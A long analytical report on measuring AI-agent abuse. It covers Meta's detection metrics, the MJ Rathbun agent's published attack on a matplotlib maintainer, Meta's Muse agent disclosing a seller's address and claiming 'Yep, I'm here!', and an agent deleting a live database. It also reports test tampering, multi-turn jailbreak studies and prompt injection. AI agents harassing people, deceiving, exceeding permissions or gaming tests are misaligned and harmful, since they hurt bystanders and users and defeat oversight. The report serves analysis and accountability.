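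Both figures could describe the same site, although they sound incompatible. If a platform removes 1,000 of 100,000 posts and 90 of those removals are mistakes, the mistakes amount to 0.09% of all posts and 9% of removals. Neither figure is specific to fake accounts. Still, a 1% error rate among the 1.1 billion accounts in the fourth quarter would mean 11 million mistakes.

### What a 99.9% detection rate leaves out

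In a submission to a committee of British MPs, Meta (2026) stated that its automated systems had found 99.9% of those 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. This proactive detection rate has stayed above 99% while quarterly removals have ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion.

Facebook's 99.9% proactive rate covers only fake accounts that Facebook found or users reported, so it does not show that Facebook finds 99.9% of all fake accounts. If a platform acts on 1,000 fake accounts and users reported one of them first, its proactive rate is 99.9%. If ten more fakes remain undiscovered, the platform has caught 99% of the total, but if 9,000 remain, it has caught 10%. The proactive rate is the same in both cases because it excludes accounts that nobody found.

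When Facebook (2021) defended its record on hate speech, it acknowledged that its proactive rate, which had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". It called prevalence the most important metric.

A single crude attack can also raise the rate. In an example from Meta's *Proactive rate*, spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link, and Meta detects the link before anyone reports it. Suppose the platform would otherwise have acted on 100,000 posts that quarter and found 90,000 of them first, a rate of 90%. Adding the 10 million raises the rate to 99.9%, though the platform is no better at finding the other posts.

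The proactive rate also depends on whether users report anything. Meta describes a scam in which a network posted AI-generated religious and political images to attract comments, then told the people who responded that they had won a prize. Many users took the original posts for generic junk and may never have reported them. Anything the platform finds without a user report counts as proactive, so a fluent AI comment that nobody reports raises the rate if the platform catches it and is absent from the figures if the platform misses it.

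### Agents in the wrong column

Facebook's fake-account total would also miss agents that operate from genuine accounts. It would not include a hobbyist who lets an agent send 500 unwanted messages from their own account, or a man who has an agent harass a former colleague under his own name. If Facebook acted on these cases, it would count them as spam or harassment, together with messages that people typed by hand.

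Conversely, a personal Facebook profile that gives an agent a name and states in the first line that it is an AI would mislead nobody, but it would presumably be fake under Meta's definition, like the spaniel's, because it represents a non-human entity. Readers would therefore learn little from a separate line for agents in the fake-account table unless Meta also said whether the agents had concealed what they were.

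Platforms would find such a line hard to fill in. A platform sees when an account logs in, what it posts and which devices or network addresses it uses. These can suggest automation, but a script that requests text from a language model may look much like an agent that chose its own targets. To tell them apart, the platform would need to know who or what made the decisions, and much of the decision-making happens on the operator's computer or the provider's servers.

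### AI in the networks Meta removed

Meta's threat reports offer more detail because they describe investigations of particular networks. They deal with what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts use false identities to mislead people. The March 2026 report covered six networks, which together had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts. That is about one Facebook account for every 760,000 the company acted on in the last quarter of 2025. These accounts were not chosen as a representative sample of the accounts Meta acts on.

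Several of the six networks used AI. A Russian network aimed AI-generated content at sub-Saharan Africa and presented it as grassroots news. A network in Pakistan used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and produce photorealistic videos in support of the central government.

According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), every influence network it described had used some form of generative AI that investigators could identify. Meta called this a meaningful change from a year earlier. The uses ranged from a generated profile photo to automated production of text, images and video, so a network would count even if people wrote every post and used AI only for profile photos. The finding is good evidence that AI has become a standard tool for influence operations, but it does very little to show that AI runs them.

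The clearest case of automated fake engagement is a network from Israel that Meta thinks worked for several paying clients. It had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some posed as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of cruder automated accounts commented on their posts, using text from a commercial AI service that the operators had connected to their own software. The comments suited each post and were meant to make the main accounts look popular so that the platform would show them to more people. The operators called the method "Mother-Child".

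About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. The network's own accounts could make up only a tiny part of that number, but Meta doesn't estimate how many of the other followers were real people, or how many followed because of the comments. Meta's description also doesn't show that the software chose whom to target or what to argue. People ran the campaign and automated the supportive comments, which is roughly what the cost of agents would lead one to expect.

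Two of the largest networks in the report were commercial frauds. One, with a core of operators in Nigeria, used more than 500,000 accounts and Pages to spread AI-generated bait for false prizes. A small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of those accounts and Pages. The other had 575,000 accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. Meta believes somebody was letting them age so that they would look more trustworthy when scammers used them. Their names, which a program appears to have generated, helped expose them because they were Hindi combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to choose.

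None of the measures represents these idle accounts well. They don't count towards prevalence while nobody uses them, however dangerous they may become, and they give users nothing to report. Once removed, they are counted as more than half a million fakes stopped. Meta attributes their creation to a script, so even this very large operation is not evidence that agents are registering accounts in bulk.

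Meta addresses agents directly and says it has "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by the groups it tracks. It adds that scammers have not automated their work from end to end, partly because they still need people to set up convincing financial entities and launder the proceeds. The statement does not rule out smaller experiments, and it dates from August, a month before Muse and Dots gave many more people access to an agent.

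Meta also concludes that its detection methods still work against operations that use AI. It caught the networks in the report through their behaviour, their technical traces and the links between accounts. But the report, like the proactive detection rate, covers only what Meta detected, so it can't show whether AI helped other networks escape detection.

Meta's section on AI and security covers people who misuse AI and explicitly excludes "AI-driven incidents or unintended behavior", which is the most important limit for assessing the claim that an agent malfunctioned. Meta makes one exception, for a test in which a mistake in an outside company's set-up let an unreleased Meta model interact with a real website. The section doesn't give the proportion of harmful posts that agents made against their operators' wishes, and readers can't work it out from the fake-account totals either.

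### Web traffic is not posting

Web traffic figures often appear in the same discussions. Companies that carry traffic for websites, such as Cloudflare, can estimate how many requests come from software and how many from people. A request is what a browser or program sends to load a page or part of one, so these estimates don't count posts, votes or messages.

Much of what agents do on the web is reading. An agent looking for a hotel in Porto that takes dogs might open 80 pages and publish nothing, while a spammer's agent could open one page and leave a fake review. The hotel search would then account for 80 times as many requests as the fraud. A growing share of automated traffic may be a problem for a website that pays for bandwidth or relies on adverts, but it doesn't show that more of the site's reviews are fake.

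Estimates of how many web pages contain AI-written text have a similar limitation, because they don't separate spam from legitimate pages. They would include both the 200 advertising sites described earlier and a plumber's page that a chatbot had edited.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside the platforms can collect public posts, where access rules allow, and look for accounts that repeat one another, post at the same times or follow the same people. They usually can't see the evidence that exposed the largest networks on Meta's platforms, such as shared devices and registration details. Once a platform deletes an account, its posts generally vanish from public view, so outsiders can no longer judge whether the deletion was right. On GitHub, Meta publishes some technical indicators from the influence networks it removes. These help others search for related activity, but they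 can't be used to recalculate a prevalence of 5%.

European law gives outsiders more information. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, including risks from inauthentic use and automated exploitation, and pay for independent audits. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* contains the resulting assessments and audits for Facebook and Instagram, along with Meta's replies to the auditors. These audits check whether a platform meets its legal obligations, which is different from independently counting its fake accounts.

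Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers who meet certain conditions use data that is already public on a large platform to study such risks. Those who pass a separate vetting process can request data that is not public. They apply through a national regulator, must be independent of commercial interests and must show that they can keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it could readily object on those grounds to sharing its methods for detecting fake accounts.

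A well-designed request could still give a vetted team a random sample of active accounts, with their registration and device data, so that the team could label the accounts itself and compare its estimate with the platform's. A sample of removed accounts would show how many had ever reached a user and how many belonged to real people. The team could probably also identify a fair amount of automation, but not determine whether an operator ordered a particular message, because the platform doesn't hold the instructions.

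## How an agent came to attack a volunteer programmer

An operator's instructions seldom become public, because only the operator and perhaps the provider have them. In the matplotlib case of February 2026, however, the operator released the agent's configuration file and quoted several messages they had sent it. The agent's blog and GitHub activity had been public from the start. People who have read all this still disagree about who decided on the attack.

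### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. His account of the incident is *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. Poor code written with AI had been straining the maintainers, so they required every change to have a human who could show that they understood it. At first, people were pasting in a chatbot's output. In the weeks before the incident, Shambaugh began to see agents that seemed to work unsupervised, which he connected with OpenClaw and with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

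One of these, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib's code, known as a pull request. The change replaced a function with a faster equivalent in three places, and the agent measured a 36% speedup. Shambaugh closed the request. According to the blogger DeepakNess, Shambaugh pointed out that Rathbun's website described Rathbun as an AI agent, and wrote that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

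About 30 minutes later, the agent commented under the closed request: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also linked to an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, with Shambaugh's full name in the title. In it, the agent claimed that a capable AI had threatened him, that he was insecure and that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the agent also presented invented details as fact, and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this".

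A second post under Rathbun's name, *Two Hours of War* (2026), logs the agent's steps. The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile, searched his past contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that made matplotlib faster. The story came to centre on one of these, a 25% speedup, which had been accepted while Rathbun's 36% speedup had not. The rule concerns who stands behind a change, not how fast it runs, so the difference looks like hypocrisy only to readers who don't know it. The log ends with plans to see whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", to consider appealing to other maintainers, and to record future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

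The agent later published an apology. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* says the agent deleted the original article, but Shambaugh wrote afterwards that it was still online.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh then collected the account's public activity and described it in a forensics post on The Shamblog. Rathbun had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into that period. Afterwards, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences.

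### What the operator said

The agent, Rathbun, was still running six days after the attack, when its operator came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's last post on the case quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Rathbun ran on a virtual machine and had its own accounts, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

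The operator had told the agent, Rathbun, to set up scheduled reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions of itself, finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. The operator also told it to run a blog and "document engagement on GitHub" there, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Day to day, the operator supervised Rathbun through replies such as "respond how you want". When Rathbun reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

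That reply removed a safeguard by telling the agent to stop bringing comments to a person, who could have read them and suggested an answer. The instruction to keep a blog documenting engagement on GitHub also covered articles about closed pull requests, so the operator had approved the outlet and the subject in advance, if not the tone.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. Shambaugh also quotes the operator as writing "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not". According to the operator, their only reply when the agent reported that people were reacting badly was "you should act more professional".

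The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days. In an apology to Shambaugh, quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, they wrote, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize". Several readers objected to the "if", one of them because Shambaugh had already described the harm in public. The operator also argued that "at worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account", but the attack came after Shambaugh had closed the pull request. One reader pointed out that the operator had taken care to protect their own accounts from the agent but not to protect strangers.

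Shambaugh asked the operator to shut Rathbun down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The operator went further and deleted the virtual machine and a rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*. This left the agent's "internal structure unrecoverable", according to the farewell note. Shambaugh had earlier appealed for the history of the configuration file. Unless the operator kept copies elsewhere, that history and the agent's own records of its conversations with the operator are gone.

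### Reading the configuration file

The file, SOUL.md, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" A language model given a character tends to write what suits that character. A programming god would be more likely to treat a maintainer's rejection of its code without review as an insult than to accept the ordinary explanation that the project had set the task aside for people.

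"Don't stand down" applies only if the agent is right, but Rathbun judged that itself, and it had a measurement showing that its code was faster. The same paragraph continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", so the agent could easily see anyone who refused a contribution as a bully. A commenter on Hacker News argued that the agent's values were ordinary enough, since people commonly admire those who call out hypocrisy, and that its real failure was misreading why Shambaugh had closed the request. That is plausible, but the file made the misreading easier.

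Other lines could have shaped the research and the writing. "Be resourceful" means checking the context and searching before asking for help. That is useful for fixing a bug, and Rathbun's search through Shambaugh's history looks like the same habit applied to a person. "Have strong opinions" is an instruction to stop hedging, and the article stated guesses about Shambaugh's motives as facts. "Call things out" seems to have been about warning the user of a mistake, and the text under it recommends "charm over cruelty", but an agent could read the heading alone as permission to criticize anybody in public. The line about free speech could have led the agent to treat publishing the article as a matter of principle.

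The section called "The Only Real Rule" didn't prevent the attack. It reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The first sentence leaves the agent to decide what counts as being an asshole, and in Rathbun's version of events Shambaugh was the one behaving badly. The second didn't protect Shambaugh's contribution history, which was already public. The third permits whatever the first two don't forbid. A narrower rule, such as a ban on publishing anything about a named person without approval, would have been much harder to argue around.

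The file ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", a permission that Shambaugh also found in OpenClaw's default version. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw feeds its configuration files to the model at every turn, and that the agent can change any of them, including its own operating instructions. One edit can therefore affect everything the agent does afterwards.

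The operator said they could not tell when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line had entered the file or changed. They suspected "configuration drift" from Moltbook, which they had connected the agent to early on. Shambaugh noticed that the free-speech line misspells "amendment" and that the opening uses "Your" instead of "You're". Models rarely make such mistakes, so a person probably wrote at least those two lines. The file also required the agent to tell its user about any change, so if drift occurred, either the agent didn't report it or the operator didn't pay attention.

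Nothing in the file is openly malicious. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, called it "a very tame configuration", and Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable it was. He saw no sign of a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training. This helps the operator's case somewhat, since many people could have written "have strong opinions" without imagining that anyone would be harmed. But the operator also combined a character that never backs down with a public blog, a stream of strangers' comments and an instruction not to ask.

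Of the five explanations for a bad act, the operator's own story best fits the explanation that the set-up made the act likely. We don't know how likely, because other agents may have run on similar files for months without attacking anyone, and nobody can now restart Rathbun with one line removed to see what changes.

### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it.

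In support of the first explanation, he noted that the agent had researched him and published two long posts faster than he thought a person could by hand. The posts contained obvious fabrications and many habits of AI-written text. The operator's statement, by contrast, had spelling mistakes, a different voice and a different kind of apostrophe. The apology and the lack of further attacks didn't seem to him like the behavior of a troll. There was also little reason to expect the story to spread.

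Shambaugh divided this 75% between two versions but didn't give a figure for each. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and neglected the agent. In the other, the file gradually changed as the agent edited it. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two, and that once the story spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

The argument that the operator ordered the attack rests mainly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, the statement and the file could be made up, and no logs exist beyond the activity on GitHub. The operator could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours and had possible motives, since OpenClaw was attracting a lot of attention. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

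He gave two reasons the attacker might have been a human posing as an agent: no attack of this type had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University had estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. It was unclear whether those people wrote the posts themselves or prompted agents to write them.

Much of Shambaugh's evidence concerns who wrote the article, but very little concerns who wanted it written. An operator could have typed "write something about this guy", and the agent would have produced the same text, with the same fabrications, just as quickly. The 59 hours show that software was running, but someone could still have given it instructions. The operator's copy of the configuration file matches the one on the agent's blog, apart from several missing lines at the end, but the operator could post to that blog. The agent wrote in a comment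 that it had received guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed there that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment.

So his combined estimate of 95% that a machine wrote the article is well supported, but the split between 75% and 20% depends heavily on the word of the person with the most to lose. The agent's apology and later restraint count against a deliberate campaign, but they would also fit an operator who ordered a single attack and then got scared.

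Shambaugh's odds add up to 100% without including the possibility that an outsider hijacked the agent. Rathbun read strangers' comments on GitHub and had spent time on Moltbook, so somebody could have planted instructions for it. He reports no sign that anyone did so before the attack.

### The sceptics

Some observers doubted the story from the beginning. Pixel Envy called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value and thought it probably involved a mix of generated text and human intervention. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that the information online could not show whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Both wrote before the operator came forward, but the operator's statement was anonymous and would hardly have satisfied them. After Schneier (2026) shared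 the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader called Daniel Feenberg replied that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack too different from the rest of the agent's writing and suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent. Someone who identifies with a character might take it personally when a project rejects that character for being an AI, and might retaliate in character. This guess is reasonable, but almost nothing is known about the operator.

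Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence for the sceptics. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents had email, a chat server and the freedom to rewrite their own instructions, but they rarely took the initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed directions. This was true even of one whose owner had told it to act autonomously. People started most of what the agents did. An agent that researched and published an angry attack unprompted would have been unusual among them.

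The contrast is weaker than it looks. Timers often failed during the study, which may explain some of the agents' passivity. Shapira and colleagues also say they never saw agents organise their own work without explicit instructions to do so. Rathbun's operator claims to have given such instructions, with reminders for almost everything and orders not to ask. The study makes it hard to believe that an agent left to itself would have behaved like Rathbun, but the operator never claimed to have simply left Rathbun to itself.

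### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh thinks people give too much weight to whether a person told the agent to retaliate. If someone did, anyone can now have a stranger researched and smeared with very little work. If no one did, the agent attacked the person in its way without being told to. If an agent can do this by accident, it would also be easy to make one do it on purpose.

From the target's side he is right, because the article would have done the same damage under any of the three explanations, and a target needs the same protection against all of them. But the explanations call for different remedies, and they matter a great deal for judging the operator. An operator who ordered an attack should be penalized, whereas one who stumbled into it might have avoided it with a better default file or a compulsory approval step before publication. Shambaugh himself doesn't seem entirely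 indifferent, since a Hacker News comment, apparently by him, describes an attack that emerged with minimal prompting as worse than one somebody had steered.

A few readers questioned whether this was harassment. One on Slashdot called the reaction "a celebration of neuroticism", and others thought the agent had a fair complaint about the rule. The article was a single attack with a follow-up, so it is a borderline case under definitions that require repetition. Still, it named a volunteer, speculated about his psychology in front of his colleagues and made claims he says were false, all because he had enforced his project's rule.

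### How an agent harasses someone

Rathbun's log shows four stages. The agent first gathers material about the target, such as old posts, past work or personal details. It then arranges the material into an accusation. A language model differs most from a scripted bot at this stage, because a scripted bot can repeat an insult but can't read seven old contributions and find a double standard in them. Next, the agent publishes the accusation where the target and the target's colleagues will see it. Finally, it watches for a response and repeats the process. Rathbun planned this last stage but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't carry it out.

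People have always been able to do all of this, and the obvious change is that it now takes less effort. The Berkman Klein Center's *Generative AI as a Vector for Harassment and Harm* (2023) quotes Sameer Hinduja, who studies cyberbullying, as saying that harassment by hand takes "at least some time, creativity, and effort" and happens one attack at a time, a limit that automation removes. In the fuller version of the article, published by the Cyberbullying Research Center, he thought it "only a matter of time" before autonomous conversational agents became a main vehicle for harassment. He also warned that victims would struggle to identify whoever was behind it.

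The effort of writing an attack matters because it gives people time to lose interest. Someone furious about a rejected contribution may draft a nasty article, reread it the next morning and delete it. Rathbun published its article within about half an hour. At that rate, it could publish 118 articles in 59 hours, each attacking a different person. Shambaugh needed hours that same day to write his reply.

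An agent also doesn't get tired, and what it publishes may stay online after the dispute ends. Shambaugh worried less about human readers, who might ask him what had happened, than about other software. He imagined an employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and being told that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. There is no evidence that this has happened, but employers do use chatbots, and chatbots search the web. Unlike a person with a grudge, though, an agent can be switched off, and Rathbun's operator could have done this on any of the six days.

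The target of an agent like Rathbun can't identify its operator, and until someone does, the target has nobody to complain to. No company runs OpenClaw centrally, and an operator who uses separate accounts and several models leaves only fragments of the activity with each provider. Shambaugh calls such agents untraceable, which is too strong, because GitHub could probably have identified Rathbun's operator if it had chosen to or been ordered to, as a Hacker News reader observed.

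Because Shambaugh knew that an agent had written the rant, he did not have to worry that an obsessive person might hurt him physically. He had already removed his details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports, and he knew how OpenClaw worked. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the same article would have been much more distressed.

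### Whether models refuse

Providers forbid this kind of use. *AgentHarm* (2024), an early collection of harmful tasks for testing agents, includes harassment and cites Anthropic's ban on using its models to "coordinate the harassment or intimidation of an individual or group". A ban in the terms of use doesn't ensure that a model refuses such requests. The original scores are out of date because the models have changed, but researchers still use the tasks.

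In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used AgentHarm's scenarios to test how agents respond when a harmful request is spread over several messages. Their software plays a user with an innocent-looking identity, breaks a forbidden job into steps and adapts each new message to the agent's last answer. Other models judge how many stages the agent has completed. Agents completed substantially more of the harmful work this way than when they received the whole request in one message. This is particularly worrying for harassment because its early stages look so ordinary. For example, a recruiter might also ask an agent to find out what a programmer has contributed to a project.

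However, more steps do not by themselves reduce a model's resistance. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused single requests with how often they refused during longer agent runs. The two rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer runs and four less often. The most likely explanation for the two findings is that resistance falls when somebody actively tries to get round it, though the studies also measured different things, one completed work and the other refusals.

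Both results combine AgentHarm's harmful tasks, so neither gives a refusal rate for harassment alone. Talokar and colleagues' test also predates the models that run most agents now. These results therefore don't show whether current models reliably refuse to harass people or readily agree to do it.

Such tests would also have missed the Rathbun case, if the operator's account is true. They measure how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful, but Rathbun's operator asked for bug fixes and a blog. The agent attacked the programmer partway through that legitimate job, without being asked to.

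Although software had helped to write the attack, Shambaugh found that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research his situation. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, said that a tool based on Claude had declined to process Shambaugh's post because it described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT instead, and Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then withdrew the article. Some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with harassment, since readers reported that people had covered the agent's pages with a phrase that makes Anthropic's models stop.

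### How many cases there are

The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry describes the attack as alleged and lists no other incident under that name. Few similar cases are publicly known. The UK's AI Security Institute saw an agent use fake identities to pressure another software maintainer, but that happened during a test. Shapira and colleagues describe agents passing libellous claims to one another in a laboratory. A reader commented on Shambaugh's last post that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had given up whole accounts as a result. If true, her experience was far worse than Shambaugh's, but nobody has confirmed it, and the bots may have been simple scripts.

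On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh and three and a half years after Hinduja's forecast, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still looking for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common, asked whether anyone was collecting them, and linked to Shambaugh's post. The public record doesn't show that agents have become a main means of harassment, but such a change would be hard to detect from that record. Rathbun was easy to recognise because its website said it was an AI agent and its target knew how to analyse its activity. If an agent posed as a person and attacked someone with no blog or programming skills, the victim would probably report it as an anonymous troll.

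## How to tell an order from a malfunction

Rathbun's operator was able to publish a configuration file, but many operators who blame an agent have no evidence beyond their word. A moderator, journalist or court weighing such a claim needs to know how often agents do such things without being asked, and how well the surviving evidence fits each explanation: someone ordered the act, the agent's set-up made it likely, nobody could have foreseen it, someone hijacked the agent, or a human posed as the agent.

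### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews technology, let Meta's agent Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He was selling a small keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. The fullest account of his settings comes from Chatbots Behaving Badly, a blog by Markus Brinsa. Robb entered pickup times, payment options and his address as the pickup location, and told Muse to keep its conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time".

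A buyer named Usman offered $10 for Robb's keyboard. Muse accepted from Robb's account and sent Usman Robb's home address. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was outside and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 Muse replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know that anyone had bought the keyboard. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating, and Muse later sent an apology in Robb's name. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, adds that Usman thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Robb didn't send a message himself until 24 hours later.

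Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. He says he also told it to stop sharing his address and tested this with friends, and that Muse shared the address again.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, quotes David Singleton of the Muse team, who was looking into the case. Singleton said that when Meta looked into similar reports, it had always found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb, the user, replied that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there.

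Both may be partly right, because Muse did several different things. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse checks each planned action against the permissions it already has and asks the user only if none of them covers it. If "Allow Always" covered Marketplace messages, it may have covered a message that contained an address or accepted a price. Robb thought he had allowed routine replies and expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer. The set-up made such messages likely, but Meta had designed much of it, and Robb says the prompt was easy to overlook.

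"Yep, I'm here!" is harder to trace to any permission. The instruction to sound human may have encouraged it, but Robb hadn't asked Muse to lie about where he was. The second disclosure is the clearest breach, since Muse did what Robb had just told it not to do, but this part of the account also depends most on his word. The original exchange is better supported, because Usman took part in it and the Guardian reviewed the messages, as EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) notes.

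Muse also told Robb that it had taken the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies, together, as permission to send the address. "I never asked you for consent to do so," it added. This explanation is plausible, but a model asked why it did something produces a likely-sounding answer the same way it produces any other text. A record of which permission Muse matched to the message would be much better evidence than its explanation.

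### Who gains from the mistake

Robb is easy to believe partly because he had little to gain from the sale. He lost the buyer and his privacy, and got a bad rating. It seems unlikely that he deliberately sent a family to his own front door to get a good story, although as a technology reviewer he could profit from one.

The same is true of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. He said the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage. Few founders would order an agent to destroy their own customers' records, so there is little reason to doubt that it did this unasked. The set-up mattered here too, because the key gave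 access to live data.

Agents seem to reveal their operators' personal details quite often. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 agents on Moltbook with their owners' accounts on X. It found that 34.6% of the agents had posted sensitive information about their owners, such as details of their jobs, health or finances, that was not in the agents' public descriptions. Some owners may have approved these disclosures, and a language model identified them, but the figure makes Robb's complaint look fairly ordinary.

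In all these cases the operator was among the victims. Spam, fake reviews and harassment usually hurt somebody else, and the operator may profit from them or enjoy them. An agent leaking its operator's address is evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but not that they often do so in ways that happen to suit the operator. The fake identities that an agent created in the UK AI Security Institute's test are closer to what a spammer would need to prove, but that was one agent in one test.

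### Why cheating is not harassment

Agents also sometimes cheat on their tasks. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests may tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. An operator accused of harassment could cite such behaviour as proof that agents do bad things unasked.

Cheating on a task is very different from harassing someone, however. An agent that cheats is generally still trying to get the result it was asked for, while insulting a former colleague rarely helps complete any task. How often agents cheat in a test also depends on the scenarios the tester chose, and an agent that mostly sorts email may seldom face anything like them. We therefore can't infer from the results what share of agents harass someone in a year.

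Fake engagement is closer to cheating. An agent told to get a bakery to four stars can reach that rating by writing fake reviews, much as a coding agent can pass its tests by changing them. The comparison lends some support to a claim of malfunction from Marta, the baker in the invented case at the beginning, whose agent posted eleven fake reviews of her rival. It would lend much less support to the same claim from an operator whose agent spent a weekend abusing one person.

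To estimate how likely a malfunction is, an investigator needs to know both how often agents commit that kind of act unasked and how often people order it. Suppose one bakery agent in 10,000 writes fake reviews unasked, while one owner in 1,000 orders an agent to write them. Of every eleven bakeries caught with fake reviews written by an agent, ten would have ordered them. Nobody has measured either rate, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about a particular case before seeing the records.

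### Instructions from outsiders

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of a stranger's web page as text, and it can treat the stranger's text as an instruction. Planting text for this purpose is called prompt injection. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists it with misalignment, hallucination and plain error among the ways an agent may depart from what its user asked. One count found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content on Moltbook. At that rate, an agent that read a hundred posts would encounter two or three, though it might ignore them all.

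*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) points out that planted text can steer an agent into editing its own configuration file, if the agent is able to edit it. Weeks after the agent reads a post containing such text, the operator may find a line in the file that they never wrote.

Outsiders can also direct an agent openly. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an agent that joined Moltbook fetched a checklist from the site's server every 30 minutes and carried it out. When the site redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. An operator could truthfully say they had never asked for a particular post, but they had agreed in advance to let their agent obey whoever wrote the list.

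A claim that planted text hijacked the agent is easier to check than most, because the text must be in what the agent read before it acted. If the operator has complete logs and can't find the text in them, the claim is weak. If the text is there, investigators still have to find out who planted it.

### What a complete log would show

With nothing missing, an audit log would usually separate the five explanations.

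| Explanation | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| The operator ordered or approved the act | A message asking for it, or a draft that the operator saw and approved |
| The set-up made it likely | No request, but broad permissions or standing instructions that point towards the act |
| The agent did it unforeseeably | Narrow instructions and permissions, and an act that doesn't follow from them |
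| An outsider hijacked the agent | A stranger's text, read before the act, that asks for it |
| A human posed as the agent | No matching action, although the post appeared on the platform |

Real logs have gaps. The instruction history needs to include the messages the operator sent through other apps and every version of the configuration file, because an operator can soften its wording after a complaint. Public instructions are easier to recover. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes. They also noticed that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist. If this holds elsewhere, a specific step in an operator's file is better evidence of what caused an act than a vague instruction to be bold.

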